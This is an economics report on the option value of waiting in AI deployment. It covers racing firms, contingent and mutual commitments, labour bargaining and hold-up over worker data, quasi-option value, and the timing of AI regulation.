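A firm that rushes to deploy gives up the value of waiting, but it can still have reason to refuse a limit and keep its options open, because a limit that binds only one firm benefits its rival. In the first table, with a possible loss of 40, both firms adopt now and each expects 15. If one firm alone promises not to adopt this year, it gets nothing, and its rival adopts at once because it expects 30 from adopting now and 25 from waiting. If one firm alone promises never to adopt, it also gets nothing, and its rival gets the whole value of the option, since it can safely wait for the news and expect 50.

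The permanent ban costs the racing firm 15, half the average payoff of 30 from adopting now, but would cost a lone firm 50. In a race this fierce, option value adds nothing to the cost, and the firm resists to keep its place. Its resistance should then no longer grow when the possible outcomes spread further apart around the same average. A company that says it must move now because of its rivals, and also that it needs more time to see how the technology develops, is giving conflicting explanations.

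A leader can still pause alone for a time without being caught. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because much of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they suggest that whether a leader is right to say it cannot pause even briefly depends on how its rival makes progress.

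### Limits that bind only if rivals accept them

A competitor-contingent commitment binds a firm only if its rivals accept the same limit. The table shows how such a commitment changes the choice when the possible loss is 40 and the limit is a promise not to adopt before next year's news.

| What the firm signs | If the rival signs nothing | If the rival signs a contingent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 |
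| An unconditional limit | 0 | 25 |
| A contingent limit | 15 | 25 |

The contingent limit never does worse than the alternatives in this table. If the rival refuses, the firm is as free as before, and if the rival agrees, both recover part of the value of waiting. A firm would prefer to sign nothing only if its rival had already bound itself unconditionally, because it could then take the market and expect 30. Anthropic's safety policy moved toward a contingent limit in February 2026, when the company dropped a promise to pause that had not depended on its rivals.

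The length of a limit matters as much as whether it also binds rivals. A permanent ban on both firms would give each of them 0, so they would rather race and get 15. A firm that objects only because its rivals would remain free to act should therefore accept a mutual pause that ends when the news arrives. If it refuses, it either expects to win the race or doubts that the other side will comply.

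The doubt may be reasonable, because once both firms have signed, one that secretly adopts expects 30 instead of 25. If the rival finds out soon enough to adopt at the same time, the cheating firm gets only 15, so inspection is a deterrent if it detects cheating that early more than one time in three. When the possible loss is 60, neither firm gains by cheating, and inspection reassures each that the other is waiting.

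Inspection also has to be quick. Fudenberg and Koh consider developers that can hide a new model until they release it. When the risk of disaster is in the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the hidden period is short, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead. With constant risk and the other values from their example, raising the rate of disaster from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable hidden period about seven times longer. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a related model in which each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. In that model, imperfect monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

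For an agreement between states, Gan draws on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, each side declares its computing hardware, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on, because hardware keeps accumulating. A state that cheated could close the gap in twelve months at the start of the pause, but in less than six after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

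The condition must also cover every rival that could take the market. If a capable firm stays out, the others either remain unbound or wait while it releases. A public statement of intent does not meet the condition either. In Qi's model, firms ignore promises that carry no penalty and release as early as before.

### When binding oneself pays

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by visibly giving up some of its own options, because others must then adjust to what it can no longer change. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that knows this may decide not to attack. Avinash Dixit (1980) applied the idea to investment. A firm that has spent money it cannot recover on extra capacity can cheaply keep output high if a competitor enters. The competitor can foresee this and may stay away. In real options terms, the firm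 has given up flexibility, and the same irreversibility that makes a lone firm hesitate to invest makes the threat of high output believable.

A binding limit on AI can also change a rival's behaviour. Suppose one developer in Qi's example, with the 70 per cent first-mover share, bound itself not to release before 2.40. Its rival would no longer fear preemption and would do best to release just before that date, with a far better model. The committed developer would earn about 0.21, the same as a follower earns in the race, while the rival's earnings would rise from 0.21 to 0.50. Both models would be better, and the committed firm would be no worse off in absolute terms. A firm would refuse such a commitment only if it minded its rival's gain or expected a late entrant's share to shrink.

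Some customers might also pay a firm 20 more for a binding promise not to use AI on their letters. A lone firm that values the option at 50 would turn them down, but the racing firm, for which the same option is worth 15, would accept. Competition therefore lowers the amount customers must pay for a limit. They will pay only if they believe the firm cannot easily withdraw, so an exit clause that reduces what the firm gives up also makes the promise worth less to them.

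## How the value of waiting shapes bargaining

The customers in the last example offered a lone firm 20 for a promise that would cost it 50, so the firm turned them down. Each side had a reservation price, the least it would accept or the most it would pay. A firm's reservation price for accepting a ban is the total cost of the ban, including the lost value of waiting.

Suppose the workers who now answer the firm's letters ask for the ban. They lose 80 in pay if the firm uses AI and nothing if it doesn't. The firm will wait until next year to learn whether AI is worth +100 or -60, and will use it only if it is worth +100. The workers therefore have an even chance of losing 80, so they expect to lose 40 and would give up at most that much for a ban, perhaps in lower wages. The firm wants at least 50 to accept one, so no payment would satisfy both sides.

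If the firm had to choose today, it would adopt AI, and the workers would be certain to lose 80. A ban would cost the firm only its average payoff of 20, so both sides would gain if the workers paid it between 20 and 80 to accept one. If the firm can wait, it can avoid using AI that turns out badly. The least it would accept for a ban then rises to 50, and the most the workers would pay falls to 40, so no price suits both.

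Option value explains why a firm refuses a ban at a particular price, but not why it would refuse at every price. If the workers stood to lose 120, a ban would be worth 60 to them, and paying the firm between 50 and 60 to accept it would leave both sides better off.

So far the workers have had to buy the ban, because the firm starts with the right to use AI. Calabresi and Melamed examined such starting points in a classic law and economics article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). If the workers held a veto instead, the firm would have to buy their consent. It would pay up to 50, and they would accept 40 or more. The firm would then use AI in the same circumstances as before, but it would pay the workers at least 40.

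The starting point can also change whether the firm uses AI at all, because what people will pay depends on how rich they are. Workers who could afford only 40 for a ban might refuse to sell their veto for less than 60. In *Labor as Capital* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, Cullen, Li and Li found that about 70 per cent of the participants they asked wanted the right to control and sell the data that their work produces. But 69 per cent would take no pay cut for a policy they supported, and only 6 per cent would give up a tenth or more of their pay for a ban on using work data to develop AI. Participants may have answered this way because they believe workers should not have to buy such a right, rather than because they think it is worth little.

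### A payment for use instead of a ban

Calabresi and Melamed call a veto a property rule. Under their alternative, a liability rule, one side may go ahead without the other's consent if it pays a set amount. Suppose the firm signs a contract to pay the workers 80 whenever it uses AI. If the news is good, the firm uses AI, pays 80 and keeps 20. If the news is bad, it does nothing. The firm still uses AI only when the news is good, as it would with full freedom, but its expected value falls from 50 to 10. The workers receive the difference of 40, which covers their expected loss.

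In this example, a ban costs the firm 50. Of this, 40 is expected harm to workers that the firm would otherwise cause without paying for it, and 10 is surplus lost to the two sides together. Part of what a firm calls flexibility is therefore an expected gain at workers' expense. Here that part is four-fifths, but the share depends on how much the AI is worth when it works.

| Firm's gain if AI works | Cost of a ban to the firm | Value of a ban to workers | Firm's expected value if it must pay 80 for use | Effect of a ban on both sides together |
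|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 0 | +10 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | -10 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 60 | -60 |

In the top row, the firm profits from AI only because the workers bear the loss. It would never use AI if it had to pay 80, and the two sides could agree on a ban at a price between 30 and 40. In the bottom row, a ban would destroy a large gain, and the firm would have a good case for refusing it.

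The firm would not sign the payment contract for nothing, because it has an expected cost of 40, but here the two sides can agree on a price. Suppose the workers accept 40 less in wages now in return for 80 if the firm uses AI. The firm's expected value stays at 50. The workers swap an even chance of losing 80 for a certain loss of 40, and people who dislike risk would accept a slightly larger wage cut to get that certainty. If the cut is 42, both sides gain. Unions have also taken money in place of a veto in the past. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2023), the dockworkers' union ILWU won a pension fund, financed by the shipping industry's new profits, that let some members retire early.

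The fee has to be the right size, however. If it were 30, the workers would lose 50 every time the firm used AI, and if it were above 100, it would work as a ban. The workers must also be able to see when the firm uses AI, which is harder with a drafting tool than with a robot on a quay.

A contract that forbids AI may already work like one that allows it for a fee. Scott and Triantis, in *Embedded Options and the Case Against Compensation in Contract Law*, treat the right to break a contract and pay damages as one kind of right to end a deal. If a court would award the workers only their loss of 80, a firm with good news could use AI anyway and pay. The ban would then cost the firm 40 rather than 50. The ban would cost the full 50 only if the workers could get a court order to stop the firm, or if the contract set damages above 100.

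*The Option Element in Contracting*, a law review article, divides an option in a contract into a premium paid at the start, an exercise price paid on use, and a length of time. The choice between a premium and an exercise price matters for AI because a premium, once paid, does not influence what the firm does next. If the firm paid the workers 40 at the start and nothing on use, its expected value would be 10, just as with the fee of 80. But in the top row of the table, it would go ahead for a gain of 60 although the workers would lose 80. The fee of 80 on use would stop the firm from going ahead in that case.

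### Why firms gain by postponing talks

Suppose a strike today would cost the firm 100. To avoid it, the firm would sign even a ban, which costs it 50. But it would rather sign the payment contract, which costs it 40 and protects the workers just as well, so the two sides could settle on that.

Now suppose the firm persuades the workers to wait for next year's news. If the AI has failed, they no longer need protection from it. If it has succeeded, it can answer letters during a strike, so a strike might cost the firm only 20, and the firm will pay no more than that to avoid one. The workers can now expect half of 20, or 10, instead of 40, so the firm has gained 30 at their expense by postponing the talks.

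The firm would have waited for the news before using AI in any case, and it uses AI in the same state whether the sides talk now or later, so none of this 30 comes from better decisions. The workers lose because their threat is weakest when they need it. Late talks therefore benefit a firm in this position at the workers' expense.

How much a strike threat weakens depends partly on the law. The United States is one of a minority of countries where employers may replace workers who strike over pay or conditions. A legal commentary, OnLabor's *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros*, predicts that employers will replace strikers with AI as well as people, and argues that laws against replacing strikers should clearly cover both. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* describes US appeals court rulings that let an employer refuse to take strikers back if it had sound business reasons for eliminating their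 jobs. An employer that installed AI during a strike could try the same argument.

Evidence from earlier kinds of automation suggests that the threat of automation can change wages before firms install anything. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared US survey data on pay with an index of how easily machines could do each job. He found that the threat lowered wages, and more so in labour markets with stronger unions. Leduc and Liu (2024) built a model of the business cycle in which the same threat holds wages down when they would otherwise rise.

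Byambasuren's *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (2025) found that exposure to industrial robots gave German manufacturers more power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. This seems to conflict with Arnoud's result, but both could hold if strong unions have won more pay for the threat to erode and weak unions are less able to resist it. The studies support the view that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position, but they do not measure how generative AI affects a strike threat.

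If the threat of adopting AI is enough to lower wages, a ban deprives the firm of bargaining power as well as the use of AI. This raises its reservation price, the least it would accept in return for agreeing to the ban. The whole increase is a transfer, because the firm's loss from higher wages is its workers' gain.

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war, including when the sides are bargaining over something that will itself affect their future strength. The side that expects to weaken can fight now or trust the other to share its gains later, but the other side will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Bargaining over AI use is similar because the firm's freedom to adopt AI affects how strong workers will be in the next negotiation. Workers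 can therefore have good reason to strike over a technology that the firm barely uses yet.

The stronger party could calm these fears by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux notes in *Bargaining over power* (2011) that states do this when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. A firm could promise not to use AI to cover for strikers. A strike next year would then still cost it 100, and it would pay the 80 if the AI worked. The firm could still postpone the talks, keep every ordinary use of AI open and learn what it wanted to. It would lose only the 30 it could have gained from the workers' weakness.

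Delay does not always help the firm. Workers who have learned to run an AI system may be harder to replace than before. Waiting also has value for workers because they too face uncertainty, and those who agree to a fee of 80 today may find that their actual loss is 150. Both sides may therefore prefer a contract that sets a date for renegotiation. However, workers generally lose bargaining power while they wait for more information.

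### Hold-up

Once one party has made an investment it cannot recover, the other can easily exploit it by demanding better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Grout set out the problem for firms and unions in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984).

Suppose an AI system costs 60 to install and earns 100 if the workers cooperate. If the two sides agree in advance to split the net gain of 40, each gets 20. Without a binding agreement, the workers can wait until the firm has paid for the system and then ask for half of the 100. The firm would get 50 after spending 60, so it does not install the system, and both sides get nothing.

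A weaker union might do better. If the workers could take only 30 per cent, the firm would keep 70, install the system and make a profit of 10. The workers would get 30, compared with 12 from the same percentage of the net gain. In this example, a union gains from the lack of a binding contract if its share is 40 per cent or less, and loses if its share is higher. Grout found more generally that the firm's profits are always lower without binding contracts, and that the union also loses once its power passes a critical level.

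Firms' fear of hold-up gives them a reason to seek early commitments from workers. But a firm can also exploit a worker's investment, and then its own freedom becomes a problem for it. Cullen and colleagues model workers whose knowledge trains an AI system while they do their jobs. Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and bargains for half, so she earns 50 without AI. If the records of her first year train a system that could produce 40 without her, the firm can fall back on that system in the second year. They now bargain over the other 60, and her wage drops to 30. The firm still employs her and still produces 100, so it is 20 better off even though the AI has done no work.

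A worker who expects this will hide what she knows if hiding costs her less than the 20 she would lose. She might keep notes off company systems or document less. If workers can hide everything at no cost, the firm gets neither the first year's output nor a trained system, and everyone ends up worse off than if the technology did not exist. Real workers cannot hide that much, but smaller amounts of hiding can still cost a firm more than the AI brings in. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the firm itself then gains by promising not to train AI on its workers' data.

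Experiments suggest that some workers do hold back. In a later version of the study, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises, half of 971 participants watched a video explaining that records of people's behaviour can train AI. Of these, 41 per cent refused $10 for the use of their past survey answers, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw a version without this explanation. The participants take online surveys for money, and their old answers are worth much less to them than a career's expertise.

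In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), Song, Zhu and colleagues came closer to real work by asking 61 professionals to handle a realistic task from their own field, such as a disputed performance review. They then extracted reusable lessons from the responses. When asked to share these lessons with AI systems, 23 of 30 participants agreed, compared with 30 of 31 who were asked to share them with human professionals. The AI group worried more about losing control and being replaced. The sample was small, but the fear of hold-up seems to reduce cooperation without stopping it, since most of the AI group still agreed to share.

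The workers' weak position comes partly from the technology. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces how a worker's correction to an AI's answer can enter a log, then a training dataset, then a small add-on to the model, and finally the next version of the assistant. Each step makes the worker's contribution harder to find or remove. When she leaves, the firm keeps using what she taught the system, and she loses access to it. Later talks can therefore change the outcome only if the firm records from the beginning who contributed what.

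In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers who each own their data stop hiding what they know, because they can sell it. But if they bargain alone and several know much the same things, the firm can train its system on any one of them, so each has to sell cheaply. Their wages can then fall below what they would have earned without AI. If the workers bargain as a group and the firm gets no data unless they all agree, both sides are better off. The model leaves out disputes inside the group, such as whether the most skilled should get a bigger share.

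Credit might also encourage people to share their knowledge. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial running from July 2026 to July 2027, a large consulting firm is letting employees train AI agents on what they know, and half of them will get recognition and better promotion prospects for doing so.

*Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets* (Malcomson, 1997) reviews how contracts can protect investments. A fixed wage that the two sides can renegotiate can protect investments in general skills, which are useful in any firm. Writing a contract that protects both sides is much harder when each invests in something useful only in that firm. Malcomson advises having one side make all such investments where possible. On this reasoning, a firm with an unusual AI system should pay for the training its workers need to use it, rather than expect them to learn it in their own time.

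Hold-up affects customers and suppliers too. Suppose a customer would gain 50 by moving its records into a supplier's AI system, at a cost of 30. If there is an even chance that the supplier will later train on those records in a way that costs the customer 60, the customer expects to lose 10 overall and does not move them. If the supplier would have made 70 from this customer, and the freedom to train on the records is worth only 50 to it, it should sign a commitment not to train on them.

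### What a refusal reveals

The examples so far assume that both sides know the odds, but a firm usually knows more than its workers about its plans. Suppose the workers think AI is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of success at their firm, and the firm knows which is true. A ban costs the firm 90 in the first case and 10 in the second. The workers' expected loss is still 40, so they offer 40 for a ban. If the firm accepts, the workers learn that it had little use for AI. If it refuses, they conclude that AI will probably replace them, and their expected loss rises to 72.

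A firm with a 10 per cent chance could also refuse, overstating the value of flexibility in the hope that the workers will mistake it for the other kind and raise their offer towards 72 for a right worth only 10. A firm with a 90 per cent chance might prefer to keep AI out of the talks altogether, because refusing would warn the workers to strike while they are strong. Spier showed in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992) that when contract terms are costly to write or enforce, the party offering a contract may leave some out to avoid revealing private information, which leads to contracts with more gaps. But workers may read silence on AI as a sign that the firm plans to use it.

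When a firm is negotiating a ban on AI use in exchange for concessions, it gains by exaggerating how much it expects from AI. If workers instead want a fee for each use, the firm gains by playing AI down so that they settle for less. A firm might tell its workers that it has no plans to use AI but cannot give up the right to do so. Both statements can be true, but a firm with secret plans would say the same thing, so its actions are better evidence of its plans than its statements.

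Offering the firm the payment contract together with the wage cut tests whether it believes its own odds. A firm that sees an even chance of success should agree to pay 80 if it uses AI in return for any wage cut above 40. The firm with a 90 per cent chance would expect to pay 72, so it would refuse a cut of 42. Refusal therefore suggests that the firm thinks it is more likely to use AI than it has admitted.

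Another offer would distinguish a firm that wants to learn more before deciding from one that wants more bargaining power. The workers could agree to postpone talks until a fixed date after the expected news, if the firm promises not to use AI to cover for strikers before or during those talks. A firm that only wants to decide later would give up very little by accepting. If it insists on a delay with no date, or on keeping AI available against a strike, it more likely wants leverage. It might have an innocent reason, such as being unable to switch off AI for one group of workers because all its systems use it, but it could show this to an outside expert.

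The price at which a firm settles is also evidence of whether it was bluffing, but only when no strike is threatened. If a firm says a ban would cost it 90 and then accepts 30 with no strike in prospect, it was probably bluffing. If it faces a strike that would cost it 100, accepting 30 is no evidence of a bluff, because even a firm that would really lose 90 from the ban would sign for nothing.

Outsiders can also compare what the firm tells its workers with what it tells investors. If it has promised shareholders definite savings from AI, it has little left to learn, and it is refusing a limit because of the profit it expects rather than the value of waiting. Finally, once the news the firm was waiting for arrives, a firm protecting a real option should either use AI or accept a limit in return for much less, depending on the news. If it asks for more time instead, it probably had another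 reason for waiting.

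## When early commitment is efficient for society

While a use of AI is still rare, a government can allow it now or later. If the use spreads and does lasting harm, the government can no longer avoid that harm. Society therefore also holds an option, and firms have no reason to protect it unless they pay for the harm.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to allow AI tutors in its schools. The tutors would bring benefits worth 20 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that any use of them, however short, does irreversible harm of 100, perhaps because pupils who rely on them never learn to write well. A neighbouring country already uses the tutors, so the government will know after one period whether they are harmful. As in the earlier examples, money later counts the same as money now.

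If the government allows the tutors at once, it expects 40 in benefits and 30 in harm, a gain of 10. If it bans them for one period and then allows them only if the neighbour's pupils have done well, it expects a gain of 70 per cent of 20, or 14. The temporary ban is better, although the tutors are worth having on average.

With these benefits and this harm, a one-period ban is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 25 per cent. The tutors would fail an ordinary net present value test only if that chance exceeded 40 per cent. If it is between 25 and 40 per cent, a government that treats the choice as now or never will allow the tutors too soon.

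### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists worked out this argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that society could either preserve or permanently develop, when nobody knew how much people would later value it in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will choose the irreversible act too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral.

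Such a planner overlooks a gain called quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, measure it by comparing what future news is worth after each choice. If the government has banned the tutors, the news is worth 14. Without the news, the government would never allow them, because one period's benefit of 20 does not cover the expected harm of 30. If the government has already allowed the tutors, the news is worth nothing, because the harm is done. The quasi-option value of the ban is therefore 14.

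An official who used only today's averages would value the ban at 0 and the tutors at 10. Adding 14 to the ban's value corrects the comparison and puts the ban ahead by 4. This lead is the value of waiting, as this report uses the term. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the correction with the value of waiting.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Quasi-option value also depends on how far people can undo the harm. Fisher and Hanemann describe lakes that take in too many nutrients from sewage. Even after the inflow stops, algae keep recycling the nutrients already in the water, and trout may never return because another fish has taken their place. A city that treats its sewage can stop if it later finds that the lake was in no danger, but if it waits and the trout disappear, it may be unable to bring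 them back.

### Rules that are hard to undo

That comparison assumes that the city can drop its rule at no cost. Pindyck (1998) argues in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that rules are often irreversible too. A power company that has installed scrubbers on its chimneys cannot get the money back if acid rain proves harmless. Adopting a rule today therefore gives up the option to wait, just as building a factory does. Kolstad (1996) analyses the tension between avoiding permanent pollution and avoiding wasted equipment in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

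Both sides in a dispute over AI rules can therefore appeal to the value of waiting, one to delay deploying AI and the other to delay regulating it.

Environmental economists found no general answer to which of these should take priority. In an earlier Kolstad model that Pindyck describes, faster learning about a permanent pollutant called for lower emissions today if cutting them involved no sunk cost. When part of the cost was sunk, uncertainty could push emissions either way. In the same decade, Ulph and Ulph argued that irreversible damage from global warming need not call for lower emissions now. Irreversibility restricts a society only if bad news would make it want to take back past emissions, and it may instead just want to emit less from then on.

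In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) argues that society should adopt a rule now if the lasting harm from delay would exceed the savings. In his example, a rule that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this figure will either rise to $30 or fall to $10, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the rule by $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years postpones the $2 billion and gives society an even chance of never spending it, a saving worth $1.330 billion today. The extra pollution would cost $1.243 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant broke down half as fast, the extra pollution would cost $1.492 billion, and society should adopt the rule immediately.

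Adopting the rule now can also become the better choice if society can reverse it later. With Pindyck's figures, this happens if repeal after ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the cost.

Greater uncertainty favours delaying the rule in this example. If the damage could move to $40 or to nothing, the advantage of waiting would grow from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the counterpart of Bernanke's. Society regrets an early rule only if the pollutant turns out to be mild, so only the mild outcome affects the gain from waiting. Saphores and Carr, however, found that when uncertainty about the pollutant itself is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Whether uncertainty favours waiting therefore depends on what is uncertain.

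In the tutors example, the ban has a lead of only 4, and a clumsy ban would lose it. Let B be the benefit per period, H the harm, p its probability, k the unrecoverable cost of complying with the ban, and r the chance that good news leads the government to lift it on time. The ban is efficient if

pH − (1 + p)B > (1 − r)(1 − p)B + k

The left side is the advantage of a ban that works perfectly, here 30 − 26 = 4. The right side is the expected loss from failing to lift the ban on time, plus the cost of compliance, here 14 × (1 − r) + k. If compliance is free, the chance of lifting the ban on time must exceed 71 per cent for the ban to be worthwhile. If schools must spend 2 on complying, it must exceed 86 per cent. If the government would never lift the ban, it should allow the tutors now.

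### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove dangerous

The supplier of the tutors would not choose the ban voluntarily. If it receives the full benefit of 20 per period, it will prefer to wait only if it must pay for at least 87 of the 100 in harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examine this gap between the interests of firms and society for a whole economy.

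In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call this event a disaster, and it would arrive at a random date. After a disaster, any sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to withdraw language models even after evidence shows that pupils learn less with them. As years pass without a disaster, society's estimate of the danger falls, whether or not anybody is using the technology.

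A sector should adopt when its gain this year exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck:

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

QN and QO are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at the rates gN and gO. The discount rate is ρ, α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it does there after a disaster. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The brackets contain the present value of what a sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

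Sectors differ in δ, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt first. Others should follow as μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. If every sector adopted at once, a disaster would leave many of them stuck with the new technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and there is an even chance that a sector gets stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table applies their formulas to two growth rates for the new technology. In the columns for firms, each firm bears only the square root of the damage, so it loses 2 when society loses 4.

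| Years without disaster | Best for society, 2.6% growth | Best for society, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% of sectors | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 92% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly. A stuck sector's yearly loss grows with the technology, so the present value of all its losses is the first year's loss divided by the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate (ρ − gN). This is 71 times the first year's loss at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 times at 3.8 per cent. Society loses comparatively little by waiting, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future.

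This result is fragile. Distant losses weigh so heavily because growth, at 3.8 per cent, almost equals the discount rate of 4 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formulas would have society finish adopting the faster technology in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36, reversing the order. The result also requires large damage. Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth calls for more adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The case for gradual adoption is more robust because it also holds for small damage.

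Firms adopt too early in every row of the table until adoption is complete. A government could correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. With 2.6 per cent growth, a sector where society would lose 4 and firms only 2 would pay 71 per cent of its output at first, and 19 per cent after 30 years without a disaster.

A uniform tax can slow AI adoption in every sector but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Firms that bear the least damage themselves always move first, and they may do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax works fully only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Otherwise, a government does better to let low-damage sectors adopt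 AI freely and bar the others until a set date, a policy Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. This requires the government to know roughly which uses could do the most damage. They think this is a reasonable assumption and note that the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a government gets evidence about harm just by waiting, as it gets news of the tutors from the neighbouring country. If no other country uses the tutors, the government learns nothing from a ban and the ban is worth nothing, so it should allow the tutors and take the expected 10. If every country waits for another to go first, none of them learns whether the tutors do harm.

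*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models adoption over two periods, where the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 20 in each period of use and, if it is harmful, does damage of 50 in each. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 5 in the first period. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, and if people can abandon AI after bad news, their expected gain in the second period is 10. Society should therefore adopt AI at once, because the expected gain in the second period exceeds the expected loss in the first.

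If people cannot abandon AI, the chance to learn whether it is harmful should lead an optimistic planner to adopt less of it and a pessimistic planner to adopt more. With the same benefits and damage and no discounting, a planner who sees a 30 per cent chance of harm would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt it in only 78 per cent of the economy by Gans's expression for expected welfare. At a 42 per cent chance of harm, the planner would adopt none if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt it in 46 per cent of the economy to find out.

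*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more general reason for the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. Irreversibility favours holding back if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. When the information comes from use, doing nothing keeps the most flexibility but produces no information.

The two models therefore suit different harms. Gans argues that laboratory testing works when a product behaves in the world as it did in the test, as medicines and building materials do. It works badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as pupils do with AI in education and users do with a new social media algorithm. A developer can find out in a laboratory whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but not how it will affect the job market. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach society about harms, and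 suggest that later work could study trying the technology in a few sectors.

Small trials can give a government most of both benefits. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) proposes more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Suppose the government lets a tenth of schools use the tutors, and the benefits and harm are a tenth as large. If the trial always reveals a harm, this plan is worth 13.6, almost as much as free news from a neighbour. But a trial can miss a harm that takes years to appear or emerges only at full scale. In this example, the trial is better than immediate use everywhere only if it has more than a five-in-six chance of detecting a harm.

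Governments can also make later corrections easier. Gans suggests investing in ways to limit damage, such as tools against misinformation, and funding research into kinds of AI that the market neglects. Nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor, shows the danger of having no developed alternative when the dominant design has problems.

### Should legislators wait?

The dispute over AI legislation is partly about which of these models fits. Rinehart (2025) applies real options to lawmaking in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. Rinehart argues that a legislature that passes a bill gives up the chance to pass a better one after seeing where problems arise. The paper adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, because US agencies already have more than 500 AI-related regulations,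 standards and other documents, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favours rules for specific applications over general ones. To show how rules can prevent learning, it cites early laws that required a man with a flag to accompany each locomotive on the road. AEI reports that when legislators repealed these laws, people did not know how fast the machines could go and failed to get out of the way.

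Rinehart's argument is sound where existing law can stop a harm in time. Elsewhere it is incomplete, because it counts what society loses by regulating too early but barely accounts for harms that become permanent while legislators wait. For the most extreme risks, Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if someone can act on what they detect. Waiting also affects businesses. As Rinehart acknowledges, a legislature that keeps its options open creates regulatory uncertainty for companies deploying AI, and by the reasoning of earlier sections, that uncertainty can make them hold back.

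Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but want them to spend a lot on becoming able to regulate. They argue that building expertise, secure testing facilities and legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. They propose reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, tests before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

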